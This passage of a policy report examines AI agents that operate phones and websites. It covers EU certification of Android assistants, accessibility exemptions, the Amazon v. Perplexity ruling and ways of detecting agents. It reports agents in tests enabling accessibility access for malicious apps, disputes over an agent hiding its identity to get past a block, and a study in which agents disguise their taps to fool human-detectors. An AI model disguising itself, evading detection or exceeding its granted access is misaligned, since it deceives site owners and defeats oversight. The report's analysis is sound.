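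With the user's consent, an uncertified assistant may watch the screen continuously, but it needs certification to operate another app on screen. This dividing line is questionable for perception-aware control because it makes a harmful tap less likely but does little to prevent a leak. According to The Hacker News, if Google shows good cause, it can ask the Commission to add a feature to the restricted list.

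Certification may test whether the assistant checks the user's intent before a sensitive or irreversible action, limits accidental disclosure of data, and meets basic standards of app security, and whether its developer has hardened it against attacks that would override the user's intent. Google needs the Commission's agreement to go beyond these tests, and Gemini must meet the same conditions.

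Google and independent certifiers will assess the assistants. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Each assessment must finish within four weeks. If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm, it may suspend a certified assistant.

Google must also let users waive the certification requirement for a particular assistant on a particular device, without hiding the option in the developer settings. This preserves the user's choice, but the setting will need protection from agents as well as from careless users, because the agents in Qian and colleagues' tests often switched on accessibility access for a malicious app.

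### Objections from both sides

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the decision "threatens device security by granting external apps sensitive and powerful device permissions". He argued that phone makers vet assistants today and that the decision removes this protection. The Hacker News notes that the certification programme was not in the Commission's April draft and appeared in the final version after Google complained.

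Apple (2026) objected to the draft in May, citing risks from accidental audio recording, access to data, and actions in other apps. Apple has a stake in the outcome because the DMA also applies to its phones. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a think-tank network, proposed opening ordinary app-level access to everyone and requiring certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep system access. The final decision also has tiers of access, but it uses a separate certification programme and lets users opt out of it.

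The opposite criticism is that Google has kept too much control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the five restricted features are close to the ones a rival assistant needs most, because they cover perception and action. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper decide which companies could benefit from this part of the law.

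Another objection in the analysis is that a condition such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" is too vague for regulators to measure. The lack of comparable tests for runtime monitors supports this concern, since two competent certifiers could reach different verdicts on the same assistant. A developer may also replace the model on its servers after the assessment.

Sources disagree about how much power Google has after certification. The Hacker News reports that Google can remove a certifier from the programme but can't revoke that certifier's approval of an assistant, while Wolters Kluwer says Google is in charge of revoking certifications. The difference matters to a developer whose product depends on access that a competitor might withdraw.

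On 29 September 2026, Google announced that it had appealed the EU's requirements on AI access to Android and a separate order to share search data. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would force Google to weaken important safeguards in Android (Orru, 2026, *Google geht gegen EU-Anforderungen zu Android-KI-Zugang vor*).

Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November, Google had asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions and to grant interim relief, which would suspend obligations while the case continued. Public reports suggested that the request for interim relief covered only the search data. If so, Google still has to prepare the Android changes unless the court rules in its favour before the deadlines.

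### Apple and Microsoft

Apple chose to withhold its new assistant, Siri AI, in the EU instead of opening the features behind it. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reported in July that iOS 27 would launch there without the assistant. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" through which outside assistants could use the same device capabilities as Siri AI, arguing that the DMA would otherwise require it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device.

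The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for a blanket exemption. An intermediary could be a sound design, since it could check every request and hide data a task did not need. But Apple would run it while competing with the assistants that depended on it, and critics raise the same objection to Google's role in certification.

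Apple's computers let outside agents do more. In November 2026, MacRumors reported that Gemini for Mac can now use apps, files and websites to complete tasks in the background, in an isolated window with a live preview. Google offers much the same kind of screen automation on Macs that it reserves for preinstalled assistants on Android phones.

Microsoft's agent workspace in Windows gives the agent its own user account and limits what that account can do. Windows can enforce those limits whether or not the model is trustworthy, but the agent's developer still has to deal with hostile text in anything the agent is allowed to open.

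### People who depend on accessibility tools

Screen readers need the broad access that makes accessibility services dangerous, because blind users need them to read text in every app, including private messages and bank balances. If app developers removed information from the accessibility tree to hide it from agents, they would also hide it from screen readers.

Google's exemption for verified accessibility tools covers screen readers, braille systems, and switch or voice controls, and tools for people with cognitive impairments can also qualify. The exemption depends on the app's purpose, not the user's needs, so the ban on autonomous action still applies to a general assistant even if a user with a motor impairment finds it more useful than any specialised product.

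The exemption carries a risk for the people it is meant to help. Verified tools do not have to show the prominent disclosure and consent screen that Google requires of other apps with accessibility access, although they must follow its other rules on data and malware. A tool that acts autonomously can misread a screen or follow instructions planted there, as a general assistant can. Its users may find mistakes harder to notice, particularly if they rely on the same tool to learn what is on the screen.

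Separate interfaces would reduce this conflict. The Commission's measures include a way for an app to hide sensitive views from an assistant that operates it through Computer Control. In principle, a bank could hide an account number from a shopping agent this way and leave it readable by a screen reader. A general assistant could also help a disabled user through Computer Control without the Accessibility API.

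### Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's agent

Opening Android would give an assistant access to the phone, but the owner of an app or website may still want to keep it out. The main court case on this conflict concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon in the user's account. It takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

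Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Their dispute centers on the user-agent string, a short text that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. A string that revealed Perplexity's Assistant would have let Amazon block the agent, but Perplexity did not use one. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first succeeded in blocking the agent.

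Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's actions. Perplexity said that its servers never connected to Amazon's, and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

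The court concluded that the Assistant was a tool and that the user was accessing Amazon with it. Smith acknowledged that earlier cases did not fit well. In one, the court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, but the court assumed the company was accessing Facebook's computers without examining whether it was. In another, a browser extension only collected data passively, while the Assistant does more.

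The ruling does not give users a general right to bring an agent to any website. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). It left other claims open, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). Amazon can also still set rules in its terms of service, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The court also relied on Comet running on the user's machine, so courts might treat an agent that browses from its developer's servers differently.

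The dispute has continued since then:

- On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported.
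- Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed parts of the amended case but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

Amazon therefore has no general court order against such agents, but it can still try to block them, and part of its case is pending.

### Who should be able to refuse an agent

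A shop has legitimate reasons to refuse some agents. An account page contains addresses and past orders, and an agent that sends screenshots to its developer's servers passes those details to another company. The shop may also have to deal with agents' mistaken purchases and the resulting refunds. Android's multi-party consent model requires the app developer's agreement as well as the user's and the platform's.

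But a shop may also refuse an agent for commercial reasons. Perplexity said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so blocking other companies' agents could help its own. An outsider can't easily tell which motive explains a particular block, and both may apply.

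On Android, a developer's ability to refuse agents access to an app depends on the interface the agent uses. Developers choose which functions to offer through AppFunctions, but Computer Control works without changes to the app and requires the user's permission, not the developer's. Developers may have little control over it beyond hiding sensitive views. The Commission's measures allow Google to let developers block automation in parts of an app, but do not require it to.

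The Chinese companies behind WeChat and Taobao resist outside agents, but they face a similar problem with ByteDance's Doubao, which can operate apps without the companies' cooperation. An app that wants to exclude such an agent first has to recognise it.

One common way to detect an agent is to look for behaviour that seems unlike a person's, such as perfectly straight swipes, very short taps or a phone that doesn't move when tapped. *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this method against an agent that disguised its actions using system-level control over the taps and motion readings an app receives. On average, detectors accepted 77.5% of the disguised actions as human. Detectors that examined touch and motion together, and had been trained on examples of the disguise, still accepted 71.1%.

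These rates apply to single actions. If the errors were independent, ten disguised actions in a row would all pass only about 8% of the time. An app that locked out a customer after one suspicious tap would catch more agents but risk locking out real people. Someone who operates a phone by voice or with a switch may produce taps without any finger movement, so such a detector could exclude disabled customers. The study did not target banking and payment apps, which have other security checks, or tests that ask users to prove they are human.

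A more reliable approach would be for the operating system to sign a statement that the input comes from an agent, not the user, and to name the agent's developer in it. A shop could then let an agent browse and fill a basket but require the user to confirm the payment personally. The shop could also easily use the statement to block every outside agent. This gives developers such as Perplexity a reason to avoid identifying themselves, unless the law or the platform limits when a shop may refuse agents.
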